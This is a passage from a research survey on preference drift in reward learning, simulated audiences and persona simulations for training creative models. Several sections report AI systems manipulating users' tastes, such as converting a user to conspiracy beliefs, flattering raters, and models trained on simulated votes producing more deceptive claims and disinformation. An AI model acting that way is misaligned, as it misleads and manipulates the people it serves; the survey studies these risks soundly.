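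Evidence that AI changes taste is also indirect. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) cites findings that recommendation systems make people's consumption more alike without making them more satisfied, and that generative AI improves individuals' creative work while making it less varied overall. But what people consume or produce can change without their tastes changing. AI could change taste more directly through contrast. Earlier experiments cited in *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (2026) found that seeing very attractive people can lower later ratings of others' attractiveness, and image generators can produce unlimited attractive faces.

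### Why old labels look like noise

An ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model gives each story a single score for the whole period its data covers. Suppose readers chose twist endings over quiet ones 75% of the time last year and 25% of the time this year. With equal numbers of labels from both years, the model gives the two endings the same score, as if readers had been indifferent all along. If three quarters of the labels come from last year, twists win 62.5% of comparisons and the model scores them 0.51 higher than quiet endings, whereas a model trained only on this year's labels would score them 1.10 lower.

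Labels can also change when tastes haven't. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that a rater's choice may depend on what they have just seen, how long they have been working and whether they have had a break, and that the available datasets usually don't record these things. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), rewording the question shifted people's choices slightly. Before concluding that an audience's tastes have changed, a developer should check that the instructions, the website and the mix of raters have stayed the same.

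### Giving older labels less weight

Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, adapt direct preference optimisation, the method that needs no separate reward model. For a pair in which someone preferred answer a to answer b, the ordinary loss is

loss = −log σ(h)

h = τ × [log(π(a) / π_ref(a)) − log(π(b) / π_ref(b))]

Here π(a) is the probability that the model in training gives to answer a, π_ref(a) is the probability the starting model gave it, and τ sets the scale. The function σ(h) = 1 / (1 + exp(−h)) is the Bradley-Terry formula again. In effect, an answer's score is how much training has raised its log probability. The loss falls as a becomes more likely relative to b, and every pair counts equally.

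Non-stationary direct preference optimisation multiplies each pair's loss by a discount:

loss = −γ^(T − t − 1) × log σ(h)

where T is the present, t is when the person made the choice, and γ is between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.95, a pair from the latest period has a weight of 1 and a pair ten periods older has a weight of 0.60. As γ approaches 1, the method turns back into the ordinary one.

Son and colleagues constructed all the drift in their experiments. In one, they took survey questions on global issues and gradually blended American answers into German, Japanese or Brazilian ones over 100 time steps. The discounted method correctly predicted more than 60% of the final preferences, and the ordinary method about 55%. In another, one reward model labelled the early pairs and a different one labelled the later pairs. When the switch came late and reversed most of the labels, the discounted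 method was ahead by as much as 20 points. When 70% or fewer of the pairs changed, the two methods did about equally well. With no drift, discounting did not hurt performance.

These results show that discounting works when preferences change in the expected way, but the researchers had information that a real developer wouldn't. In one set of experiments, they calculated γ from the date of the switch. Their mathematical guarantee likewise assumes a known limit on total drift. With that limit fixed, the error bound shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/4), where n is the number of pairs, so halving it takes 16 times as much data. Standard guarantees for fixed preferences require only four times as much.

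A developer who doesn't know how fast tastes are moving has to weigh staleness against noise. Suppose that a company collects the same number of labels every month and multiplies a label's weight by γ for each month of its age. The half-life, the time after which a label counts half as much, is ln 0.5 / ln γ. The statistical weight is the number of months of equally weighted labels that would give an equally precise estimate. For a long history, it is

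(sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights) = (1 + γ) / (1 − γ)

| Monthly discount | Half-life | Statistical weight | Average age of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 13.5 months | 39 months of labels | 19 months |
| 0.90 | 6.6 months | 19 months of labels | 9 months |
| 0.80 | 3.1 months | 9 months of labels | 4 months |

If the share of people who choose spare prose falls by half a point every month, the estimate lags by 9.5 points with a discount of 0.95 and by 2 points with a discount of 0.80. But with 100 labels a month, random error is about 0.8 points at 0.95 and 1.7 points at 0.80. Counting both errors, a discount of 0.80 is better only if the share moves by more than about one point a year, or about three points a year with ten labels a month. A company with few labels and a slowly changing audience should therefore keep its old data.

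### Other ways to keep up

The most direct alternative is to collect the labels again. At nine votes per pair, relabelling LitBench's training pairs every quarter would cost about $1.4 million a year. Relabelling a sample is cheaper and shows which old labels still hold.

A small fixed set of items, rated again each quarter, can show when relabelling is necessary. Because the items stay the same, changes in the policy's writing can't affect the ratings. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, recommends similar calibration tasks and periodic audits for annotators whose labels drift. Detecting a fall from 58% to 48% in the share that prefers spare prose, with 80% probability, takes about 390 independent votes per round. Detecting a five-point fall takes about 1,550. Repeating some items within a session, as Keswani and colleagues did, gives an estimate of noise to compare with the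 change between quarters. A returning panel shows whether individuals have changed. Newly recruited raters show whether the audience has, and they haven't had a chance to tire of the items.

Change-point detection is a way to estimate when preferences shifted abruptly. For example, developers can monitor the reward model's accuracy on new labels for a lasting drop, then retrain the model on labels from after the drop. If accuracy falls from 70% to 60%, about 350 labels before and 350 after give an 80% chance of detecting the change. The method works better for sudden shifts than for slow trends, which have no single date of change. A drop can also mean that the policy has started producing outputs unlike those the reward model was trained on.

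Some recommender systems model time explicitly. They might predict a person's rating as

score at time t = lasting score + change by time t

A model of this kind can learn that people still dislike six-fingered hands but have become bored with twist endings, whereas a discount reduces the weight of older evidence about both at the same rate. But the model needs enough data from different dates to separate the two terms. In Son and colleagues' experiments, just adding the time step to a language model's prompt brought no meaningful improvement.

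A reward model could also adapt to a few recent choices without retraining. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) argues that this is impossible in general if the model sees only which option each person chose, even with unlimited data. Adding the time each person took to decide makes adaptation possible in theory, and it improved results on real decision data. A quick choice may indicate a strong preference, which the choice alone doesn't show.

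The best method depends on why the labels changed. Keswani and colleagues suggest giving recent choices more weight when someone has really changed their mind, and using training methods that tolerate noise when someone is wavering. Discounting the old choices of someone who is wavering throws away useful data. The two cases often can't be told apart from choices alone, so they recommend also asking people for their reasons.

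### When the system changes what people like

All these methods treat recent labels as the best evidence of what people want, which is a problem if the system has influenced the people who supply them. If a writing service gets its readers used to cliffhangers, they will prefer cliffhangers in the next round of labels, and a method that discounts older labels will give these new ones the most weight.

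Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyse this problem mathematically in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Reinforcement learning usually assumes one fixed reward function, but they let the reward depend on the person's state of mind, θ, which covers preferences, beliefs and emotions. Actions can change θ, and the same action can earn a different reward under each θ. Before training a system to maximise reward, a developer has to decide which θ to use when calculating it.

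Take a reader who gives long novels a 6 and thrillers a 3. After a month of nothing but thrillers, her taste changes, and she gives thrillers a 9 and novels a 2. A service can send her one kind of book for a year. Its total reward depends on whose taste counts:

| Judged by | Reward for each month | A year of novels | A year of thrillers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her initial taste | R_θ₀ | 72 | 36 |
| Her taste at each moment | R_θₜ | 72 | 102 |
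| Her final taste | R_θ_H | 72 | 108 |

Judging by her initial taste protects her from the service's influence, while the other two rules reward the service for changing her. If the books were swapped, so that she started out preferring thrillers and learned to love long novels, the numbers would be identical, but many people would welcome the change. Judging by her initial taste would still rule it out. Carroll and colleagues likewise say of their own examples that the mathematics alone can't show whether an influence is good.

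Each rule has further weaknesses. Judging an AI by a user's initial tastes can lock the user into them. A therapy chatbot, for example, might keep encouraging unhealthy ways of thinking that the user endorsed at the start. This rule doesn't even prevent the AI from influencing the user. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate being one. An assistant that serves his initial ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, however unhappy he becomes.

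Judging by the taste at each moment resembles what recommender systems do when they maximise clicks over time. In Carroll and colleagues' main example, a man objects to conspiracy theories, so showing him one scores -100 points. But it also turns him into a believer, and each one after that scores +100. Over three or more steps, the best policy is to convert him. Judging by the final taste gives his original objection no weight, so converting him raises the score even if the system looks only one step ahead. Carroll and colleagues compare this rule to the usual preference training for language models, in which people judge an answer after reading it. A model can then score higher by flattering or misleading them.

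Shortening the period over which the system plans helps only in some cases. In the example with novels and thrillers, a service that judges by the taste at each moment gains nothing from changing the reader if it plans over one month (3 against 6 without the change) or two (12 against 12). It does gain if it plans over three months (21 against 18) or more. But a system that plans over a short period will also choose clickbait, because the clicks come immediately and the loss of trust comes later.

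Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules. The most cautious allows a policy only if the person would rate it at least as highly as doing nothing in every state of mind they could reach. If the reader would otherwise have gone on reading novels, this rule forbids the year of thrillers, because she would rate it lower by her initial taste. It also forbids teaching a thriller reader to love novels. In many situations, the rule allows the system only to do nothing. The analysis also assumes that the developer knows how people's tastes respond to the system and what would happen without it, but a real developer would have to estimate both.

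### Later replies

Kanwal and Tran argue that the cautious rule comes close to recommending inaction, and that influence is normal and not necessarily bad. *Cognitive and affective reflection increases appreciation for less preferred subcategories* gives an example of influence that few would object to. Training that encouraged people to reflect on kinds of art they liked less made them like that art more and look at it for longer, without changing their appreciation of their favourite kind.

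Instead of forbidding influence, Kanwal and Tran propose limiting it. Let Δ_t be the distance at time t between people's expected preferences with the system and their expected preferences under some baseline. A system is acceptable only if

Δ_t ≤ δ at every step, and Δ_0 + Δ_1 + … + Δ_T ≤ B

where δ limits the change at any one time and B limits the total. The baseline might be minimal intervention or, in education, a human tutor. Further constraints require that the system doesn't make people's factual beliefs less accurate, doesn't set their short-term wants against their deeper values, keeps their options open when it is unsure what they want, and leaves them able to endorse what happened.

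Kanwal and Tran only sketch this approach, and give no values for the limits or tested way to measure preferences. The limits would restrict a move from novels to thrillers as much as a move from thrillers to novels. Asking people whether they endorse the change could distinguish the two moves, but Kanwal and Tran would ask at the end, when someone whose taste the system has changed may well approve. This is the weakness of judging by the final taste, although the limits reduce how much the system could exploit it.

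*Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) makes a related case for collecting judgements later as well as at the moment of use, because people may change their minds once they know the consequences. Later judgements would help with flattery that people come to regret, but not with a change of taste they don't notice.

A developer could estimate how much a service changes users' tastes by keeping a random group of them on an unchanging version and having everyone rate the same fixed set of stories each quarter. If fashion or age were the cause, both groups' ratings should change by about the same amount. A difference between the groups would point to the service. The comparison would miss any influence that spreads through the wider culture, since people using the unchanging version also hear about and read what everyone else likes.

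## Training against simulated audiences and societies

Asking people for fresh judgements every few months is slow, and a popular service may already have changed the tastes of the people it asks. An artificial population could in principle avoid both problems. If no rules define good taste, a developer can build artificial readers that react to every new story and train the model on their reactions, much as self-play trains a Go program on the results of millions of games. Training could then cover millions of stories without anyone reading them.

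A simulated audience is a set of personas, each describing a person for a language model to play. The personas react separately, and their tastes stay the same throughout training. In a simulated society, the members also see each other's works or reactions, and their tastes can change as a result.

Simulated audiences and societies can both produce a large amount of feedback. If twenty personas each vote on 1,000 pairs of messages, they produce 20,000 votes, which would take one person nearly 170 hours at half a minute each. The feedback can also be varied, because members with different tastes can disagree about a story. Their separate votes would distinguish a story that splits readers from one that everybody finds tolerable.

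Tastes can change only in a simulated society. A fixed audience would reward the thousandth twist ending as much as the first. The members of a society could tire of twists, copy each other and follow fashions, so a writing model would have to keep producing something new. Simulated readers are useful for training only if they react roughly as people do.

### Programs that tire of what they have seen

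Programs with changing tastes are older than today's language models. *The Digital Clockwork Muse* (Saunders and Gero, 2001) describes a society of agents, programs that act on their own, which search for novel artworks. Each agent assesses how interesting a work is, sends particularly interesting ones to other agents, and can reward an agent for finding one. Saunders and Gero varied how much novelty the agents looked for and studied how this affected the artworks and the agents' social organisation.

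A score based on novelty changes without anyone adjusting it. As a simplified example, measure a picture's novelty from 0 to 1 by how much it differs from the pictures an agent has already seen, and let

interest = 1 − |novelty − preferred novelty|

Suppose an agent's preferred novelty is 0.6. The first spiral it sees has a novelty of 0.6 and gets the top score of 1. After the agent has seen many spirals, another one has a novelty of only 0.1 and scores 0.5, so the agent in effect likes spirals less, even though the scoring formula hasn't changed. A picture unlike anything the agent has seen has a novelty of 1 and scores 0.6, so the agent doesn't simply prefer the most novel pictures.

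Novelty is only one part of taste, since a garbled story can be very novel. Andrus and Fulda, in *A Data-Driven Architecture for Social Behavior in Creator Networks*, let agents care about several qualities at once. They describe each work by a list of measurements, such as a song's tempo, key and sentiment. Every agent has an ideal value for each measurement, and a weight for how much it matters:

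value of a work = −(w_1 × |s_1 − t_1| + w_2 × |s_2 − t_2| + …)

where s is the work's measurement, t is the agent's ideal and w is the weight. A perfect work scores 0. If an agent's ideal song has a tempo of 0.5 and a sadness of 0.8, with weights of 1 and 2, a song with 0.7 for both scores −(0.2 + 0.2) = −0.4. The agent gives the song a "like" if this is above a set threshold. The designer can also give all agents the same ideal for some measurements, for example to make every agent want poems that rhyme. Such rules resemble the faults that nearly all human readers dislike.

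An agent's weights rise when others like its work or when it sees work it likes, and otherwise they fall. Its ideals occasionally move, usually towards the works it has just judged but sometimes away from them. They move less often when the weights are higher, so praise makes an agent's taste more stable. If the threshold for a like stays the same, praise also makes the agent harder to please. For example, doubling both weights would lower the song's score from −0.4 to −0.8.

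Andrus and Fulda compared their simulated society with three online communities: Scratch, where people share programming projects, the story site FanFiction, and r/ArtCrit, a Reddit forum for criticising artwork. They measured things like how often people return each other's comments and how unevenly comments are spread over works. On a scale where 0 means that every work gets the same number of comments and 1 means that a single work gets them all, r/ArtCrit scored 0.49 and Scratch 0.90. They could reproduce the patterns of all three communities by adjusting the simulation's settings. But these patterns show only who pays attention to whom, so a simulated society could match them exactly even if it liked songs that people hate.

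### Standards that nobody set

Creative autonomy is a proposed standard for programs that go beyond learning their programmer's taste. To meet it, a program must be able to evaluate a work without asking anyone and change its standards without being told when or how. It must not do either purely at random.

Under this proposal, a program is more likely to develop its own standards through contact with many critics than in isolation. It starts with only an estimate of what each critic likes, and it weights some critics more than others, perhaps because they are popular or have praised its work. At first, its opinions are therefore a mixture of theirs.

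The program can develop standards of its own when the mixture conflicts with another requirement. Suppose that a critic praises one of the program's poems and later condemns a very similar one. The program corrects its estimate of the critic's taste, which lowers the value it calculates for the first poem. If its designers also require it to keep rating its past successes highly, it must add a rule of its own that restores the poem's value. Explaining its judgements can also lead the program to new standards. When a critic asks why it rated a work highly, it may give a simpler reason than the real one and then use that reason in later judgements.

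A single critic could exploit these mechanisms, for example by giving extreme and inconsistent ratings until the program's standards matched his own. With many critics, no single critic has that much control. If several programs also judge each other's work, they might form groups with similar styles that nobody planned.

The proposal is theoretical, and a program that is hard to steer doesn't necessarily have good taste. If a program can abandon its critics' standards, it can also abandon its readers'. An artist may want this, but it is a problem for a developer who wants a reward that predicts what readers enjoy.

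### An art school made of language models

Language models let researchers describe artists and critics in words instead of numbers. *Creative Agents* (Imasato, Miyazawa et al., 2024) simulated a small society based on the psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi's theory of creativity, in which individuals produce new works, experts select the ones worth keeping, and a cultural domain passes these on to the next generation. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro played two art students and a mentor. The domain was a description of their school and a ranked list of significant paintings, which at first contained only famous real ones.

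Each of the 15 rounds works as follows:

1. The students describe their new paintings, and an image generator draws them.
2. The mentor writes a critique of each painting. If another program classifies the critique as positive, the painting earns a significance point.
3. The mentor also reconsiders the older paintings, which can earn another point each.
4. Keywords from the three highest-ranked paintings go into the description of the domain for the next round. Each student's response to the critique becomes part of that student's own description.

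All points lose half their value at regular intervals. A painting with 8 points that earns no more will have 1 left after three halvings, so new work can displace old favourites. The critiques and keywords that students receive change their taste, while only the keywords affect the mentor.

Imasato and colleagues compared these students with isolated ones who received no feedback. In a study with 100 participants, the society's works won 424 comparisons for creativity and the isolated students' works won 376, a difference that chance could explain. Among the 40 participants who said the captions had influenced them at least moderately, the isolated students led 171 to 149. The researchers considered this group more informative because the image generator often left out what the students had described. In this group, the society's later works did not do significantly better than the isolated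 students' later works (p = 0.1).

The society's descriptions were slightly more varied, with an average similarity of 0.76 compared with 0.79. One isolated student made a dragon the main subject in 14 of 15 rounds, but none of the other seven did anything similar. The society also had only one mentor, so we can't tell from it what contact with many critics would do.

In a separate demonstration, a critic told an artist to be more experimental. The artist's next "painting" was a long statement about defying convention that described no particular picture. In the main experiment, 5 of the society's 120 descriptions had a similar fault. No model was trained on the feedback, which changed only the text that the language models read.

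### Training on a society's drafts and revisions

In *Training Socially Aligned Language Models in Simulated Human Society*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2024) trained a model on the interactions of a simulated society, though the subject was social values and not art. They placed 100 agents on a ten-by-ten grid. When an agent received a controversial question, it drafted an answer and showed it to nearby agents, which rated the answer and explained their ratings. The agent then revised its answer. Each agent could also look up its earlier answers to similar questions, which helped it stay consistent. Separate observers rated the answers from 1 to 7 for how well they matched social values and how engaging they were. The simulation stopped when the product of the two average ratings no longer improved.

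The researchers ran three such societies, each with a different OpenAI language model playing the agents, and turned the records into 169,000 training examples. They used these to train Alpaca, a small model that had not taken part. It learned to favour highly rated answers, then to write feedback, and finally to respond to a bad answer with both feedback and a better answer. When learning from rated answers, it minimised

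loss = L_best + λ × sum over the other answers of max(0, L_best − L_i + (r_best − r_i) × M)

Here L is the ordinary loss for imitating an answer, which is lower when the model assigns the answer a higher probability, and r is the answer's rating. M scales the difference in ratings, and λ sets the weight of the comparison. Suppose that M is 0.1, that the best answer has a rating of 7 and a loss of 1.0, and that two other answers, rated 6 and 3, each have a loss of 1.2. The answer rated 6 adds nothing to the sum, because 1.0 − 1.2 + 0.1 is negative. The answer rated 3 adds 1.0 − 1.2 + 0.4 = 0.2, so training continues to make it less probable.

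Liu and colleagues report that their method outperformed existing ones on six tests of social values. The revisions would be useful for fiction too because, unlike a score, they show how to improve a weak draft. But a built-in rule gave the agents an incentive to bring their answers closer to accepted values, and the language models playing them had already learned a great deal about what people find acceptable, so the society didn't have to work out its values for itself. A society of story critics would likewise start with whatever its language model had learned about good stories. Discussion could bring out that knowledge but couldn't add evidence about what readers like.

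### Training on the votes of twenty personas

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) used an audience of separate personas to train two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news stories. Each task had 1,024 training items, and a model wrote two messages for each. Twenty personas, all played by GPT-4o mini, then commented on both messages and chose one. The personas came from short character biographies, including one of Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*.

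The simpler training method teaches the model to imitate the message that most personas chose, along with the reasoning the model wrote before it. The other method also teaches the model to predict what the personas thought:

loss = −log P(winning message) − λ × sum over the 20 personas of log P(persona's comments given both messages)

A vote applies to a whole message, while a comment can identify the sentence that persuaded someone. Both methods discard some of the differences within the audience, because a vote of 11 to 9 selects the same winner as a vote of 20 to 0.

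The simulated audience then compared the trained models with the originals on items not used in training. The table shows by how many percentage points each trained model's vote share exceeded 50%.

| Task | Qwen, votes only | Qwen, votes and comments | Llama, votes only | Llama, votes and comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | +0.1 | +0.5 | +6.3 | +5.9 |
| Elections | +2.4 | +3.0 | +4.2 | +4.9 |
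| Social media | +5.4 | +7.5 | +2.8 | +2.4 |

The comments helped slightly on average, but the model trained only on votes gained more in two of the six cases. The same language model played the voters during training and testing, so some of the gain may come from matching its style, as El and Zou acknowledge.

They therefore tested one of the trained models on people. Participants read pairs of descriptions for 49 products, one by the original Llama model and one by the version trained with comments, and said which would make them more likely to buy the product. Participants chose the trained model's description in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%, almost exactly its 55.9% win rate in simulation.

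This is encouraging evidence that training on simulated reactions can produce text that real people prefer. The estimate is less precise than one would expect from the number of votes, because only 38 people took part and they probably had similar opinions of the same product. El and Zou treated the votes as independent, which gives a 95% interval from about 53% to 59%. If the trained model's true share of votes varied between products with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, the interval would run from about 51% to 61%. The test also covered only one model's sales pitches, and participants voted without buying anything.

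### What the votes also encouraged

El and Zou called their paper *Moloch's Bargain* because they found that success with the audience came with more deception and other harmful content. The models were instructed to stay faithful to the source, but one trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention the material, and one post raised a bombing's death toll from at least 78 to 80. The table shows the percentage of messages in which GPT-4o found each of five problems.

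| Problem | Qwen, original | Qwen, votes only | Qwen, votes and comments | Llama, original | Llama, votes only | Llama, votes and comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading sales claims | 0.9% | 1.4% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.4% | 2.6% |
| Election disinformation | 5.7% | 7.0% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% | 6.4% |
| Populist language | 26.7% | 30.0% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 24.5% | 25.0% |
| Encouraging unsafe acts | 1.6% | 1.7% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.2% | 1.4% |
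| Social media disinformation | 1.7% | 4.0% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 6.6% | 5.5% |

Most of the problems became more common, but many started from very low rates. When Qwen trained on votes alone, its misleading sales claims rose by 57%, or about five more pitches in 1,024. That version won only 50.1% of its sales contests, so the extra claims gave it almost no advantage. The clearest increase was in Qwen's social media posts, where disinformation nearly tripled. Llama's posts, however, gained votes while disinformation fell from 7.8% to 5.5%.

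Some of the headline figures combine results from different models. The abstract pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but the Llama model that gained 6.3 points had only a 5.7% rise in deceptive marketing. The 14% rise came from the version trained with comments. For elections, the abstract pairs Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's increases in disinformation and populism.

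The results also depend on how disinformation and populism were defined. A message counted as disinformation if it included any number that wasn't in the source. This test would flag a correct figure from elsewhere but miss an invented quotation. The check for populism looked for phrases such as "take back", which may be crude but aren't necessarily false.

El and Zou repeated the training with personas described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The models again gained votes, and again made more misleading sales claims and used more populist language. But election disinformation didn't change on average, and encouragement of unsafe acts fell slightly. The side effects therefore depended partly on how the researchers described the audience.

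Training on votes from simulated personas can also encourage faults in short stories, though not the fault of misstating a product's material. If the personas favor striking phrases, as hurried raters might, the model would learn to overuse them.

### Simulated viewers for a student film

The studies of art-making societies described so far didn't train a model on the societies' reactions, and the two training experiments weren't about art. In *Bridging Creative Intent and Visual Quality*, Savytski, Lei and colleagues (2026) used a simulated audience's reactions to improve AI-generated videos, also without training a model on them. They built personas from YouTube users' comments, using 30 comments per user, and added simulated film critics based on published reviews. Language models playing these personas write feedback on key images or clips from a video. Another model sorts the complaints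 by urgency, and the system revises the video generator's instructions accordingly.

Two one-minute videos each went through five rounds of feedback with 30 simulated viewers and 20 critics. In a story about a man travelling to a job interview, the critics objected to the predictable plot, while the viewers complained about how oddly he held his phone. Both groups wanted a more crowded station. Different personas can thus produce usefully different feedback, although the plot is much harder to fix than the way he holds his phone.

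High-school students then used the system to make a ten-minute film about an AI that takes control of humanity. An audience at a local high school gave the finished film an average of 4.1 out of 5 and an unrefined version 2.4. The students wrote the script, decided when to ask for feedback and approved every change, so the ratings can't show how much of the improvement came from the simulated viewers. A fairer test would give another group of students the same tools and number of revisions, but no simulated feedback.

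The records of such a project could also become training data. Each change a creator approves leaves an earlier and a later version of the same scene, which form a preference pair. Unlike a persona's vote, this pair would include a human decision.

### Why a closed loop drifts away from people

A developer could instead remove people from training by having one model create works and another judge them, with both learning from the results. In a personal note on taste, anruigu (2026), a researcher who has worked at xAI, gives an admittedly contrived example with internet memes. The judge comes to rely on superficial patterns, such as absurdity and random combinations of words. The generator can easily produce these, so it makes more of them, and the judge keeps rewarding them because it learns from the generator's memes. Eventually the two models agree perfectly on which memes are good, but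 the memes are nonsense and no person finds them funny.

This can happen gradually. Suppose that people like memes with an absurdity of 3 out of 10, and that the judge starts with the same taste. In each round, the generator makes memes 0.5 points more absurd than the judge's ideal, and the judge's ideal then moves halfway towards them, so it rises by 0.25 points a round and reaches 8 after 20 rounds. The newest memes are never more than half a point from the judge's ideal, so its scores don't reveal the drift.

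Self-play in chess avoids this drift because the rules never change. A developer could likewise freeze the judge, but the generator could then learn to exploit the judge's fixed errors.

Adding more judges may not help either. Twenty personas played by one language model may well share that model's bias toward absurd memes, and letting them influence each other could strengthen that bias.

A simulated society's tastes must be able to change because people's do, but it is difficult to make them change in the same direction. Even in a perfectly realistic simulation, tastes might diverge from people's, because fashion depends partly on luck, as in Salganik and colleagues' music experiment. A developer could run the simulation many times and reward only works that succeed in most runs. This would reduce the effect of luck, but not the effect of a bias that every run shares.

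The remedy that anruigu suggests is to bring people back into the loop, by periodically training on memes that people have rated for humour. In the example with made-up numbers, suppose that after every round these ratings move the judge's ideal back by a fraction c of its distance from people's taste. The remaining distance then settles at

distance = 0.25 × (1 − c) / c

If c is 10%, the judge ends up 2.25 points away from people's taste, and if c is 30%, it ends up about 0.6 points away. Collecting more ratings at the start wouldn't help, because the judge in this example was already perfect then.

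The system could also request human ratings whenever it is very uncertain, as anruigu proposes, which would reduce the number of ratings needed. But a judge that has drifted along with its generator may have low uncertainty about every meme and so request no ratings. Regularly collecting human ratings for a random sample would reveal the drift even then.

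## How well simulated people predict real reactions

Any simulated reader that developers can build today gets some human reactions wrong from the start, unlike the judge in the meme example, which began with exactly the same taste as people. Researchers measure these errors by asking real people and simulations of them the same questions and comparing the answers.

### Building and testing a simulated person

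The simplest way to simulate a person is to put a few demographic facts into a language model's prompt, such as "a 43-year-old nurse from Ohio who votes Republican", and ask how that person would answer a question. A richer prompt might contain a life story, the person's answers to other questions or the transcript of a long interview. A developer can also train the model on records of what people have said or done.

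Some tests of simulated people check whether each one gives the same answer as the real person it simulates. Others check whether a whole group's answers are distributed like the real group's, or whether a change that makes real people like something more also makes simulated people like it more, by the same amount. A simulation can pass one of these tests and fail another. For example, it could predict the right share of people who like a story but be wrong about which people like it.

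### Matching one person's answers

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) compares several kinds of prompt for simulating the same people. An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their lives and opinions. The participants also answered the General Social Survey (a long-running survey of American attitudes), filled in a personality questionnaire, played games for real money and took part in five psychology experiments. They repeated these tasks two weeks later. In the current version of the research, Claude Opus 5.5 read the information about one person at a time and answered as that person, without seeing the answers it had to predict.

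On the survey, people gave the same answer both times for 79.5% of questions. Normalised accuracy takes this inconsistency into account:

normalised accuracy = simulation's accuracy / people's own accuracy on retest

A simulation built from an interview matched 69.4% of answers. Dividing by the retest figure of 79.5% gives a normalised accuracy of about 87%. But giving everyone the most common answer in the sample, which uses no information about the person, matches 59.3% of answers, or 75% after normalisation. The last column of the table therefore shows how much of the gap between this baseline and the retest figure each method closes.

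| What the model knew about the person | Raw accuracy | Normalised accuracy | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (most common answer) | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| A short self-description | 59.7% | 75% | 2% |
| Demographic facts | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% | 87% | 50% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| The same, with training on other people's answers | 75.2% | 95% | 79% |
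| Retest | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

The original version of the research became known for a figure of 85%. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out that this figure was also normalised, not a raw rate of agreement. A normalised score can exceed 100%. If someone answers yes to a question 90% of the time, two of their answers match 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), but a simulation that always answers yes is right 90% of the time, so its normalised score is about 110% (0.9 / 0.82).

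The interviews clearly contained useful information, and a fifth of the transcript was enough to reach 67.1%. But they directly answered about one survey question in ten and gave a basis for inferring the answers to about four in ten more. An interview about someone's life would probably reveal less about how they will react to a story that hasn't been written yet. The interviews and surveys gave the model a lot of information about people's attitudes but didn't improve its predictions of their choices in the money games. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.27 with demographic facts, 0.29 with interviews and surveys, and 0.28 from predicting the average choice for everyone.

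### Predicting a group

A reward for a general audience only needs to predict how many people will like a story. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, combined 20 datasets to test predictions of this kind, including opinion surveys, moral dilemmas and economic choices. A model predicts what share of a group chose each answer, and the score compares its error with that of assuming that every answer was equally common:

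score = 100 × (1 − distance of the prediction from people's answers / distance of equal shares from people's answers)

The distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted and actual shares. If 80% of people chose yes and 20% no, a prediction of equal shares is 30 points away. A model that predicts 62% and 38% is 18 points away, which is 40% closer, so it scores 40. A prediction of 98% and 2% would also score 40, so the score alone doesn't show whether a model overestimates or underestimates how much people agree. The published scores use the equal-shares distance averaged over each dataset, not the distance for each question.

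Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored highest of the 45 models, at 40.80, and ten models scored below zero. Letting Claude reason first lowered its score slightly, to 39.46. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and larger models generally did better, so newer ones may score higher.

Jester, a collection of joke ratings, is the part of SimBench closest to artistic taste. Even the best models often predicted these ratings less accurately than a baseline that assumes every answer is equally common. Hu and colleagues suggest that safety training stops models from imitating unusual or objectionable views, which might explain failures on offensive jokes better than on harmless ones. The models only had to predict the ratings of Jester's users as a whole, so differences between individuals can't explain the failure.

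Hu and colleagues compared 13 language models before and after instruction tuning, which trains a model that continues text to act as an assistant. Tuning raised scores by up to 40 points on questions where people mostly agreed, but lowered them on questions where people's answers were spread almost evenly, as they often are on matters of taste.

A specialised simulator did better at predicting how groups differ. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) reports that the simulator got the direction of a difference right 84.3% of the time, where predicting no difference would count as 50%. It was less impressive at estimating size. On new questions from familiar surveys, its predictions were off from people's answers by 4.5 points on average, only slightly better than the 5.6 points from giving every group the national figure.

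### Ten personas against one reader

Developers often use a panel of personas because they expect it to represent an audience better than a single judge would. *Do Synthetic Personas Predict Real Audience Response?* (Maiorano, 2026) tested this on Upworthy's headline experiments. Maiorano wrote ten personas inspired by the demographics of American social media users at the time. Each persona scored every headline three times, from 0 to 1, on how likely the persona was to click. For comparison, the same language model scored each headline 30 times as a generic reader with no persona.

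Across 188 experiments with a clear winner, the generic reader predicted clicks better than the personas with both models tested. With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the personas' average score identified the most-clicked headline 39.1% of the time, compared with 54.8% for the generic reader. With GPT-4.1, the figures were 42.0% and 61.7%. Guessing would be right about 30% of the time in a larger selection of similar experiments. The personas were also worse at ranking all the headlines. On a scale where 1 means the same order as the clicks and 0 means no relation, the personas averaged 0.08 and 0.09 with the two models, and the generic reader averaged 0.34 and 0.35.

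When prompted as a generic reader, the model may draw on everything it has learned about popular headlines, while a persona may lead it to predict clicks from stereotypes of pensioners or students. Maiorano did not test this explanation. His prompts also left out the pictures and described someone browsing social media, although Upworthy had measured clicks on its own website.

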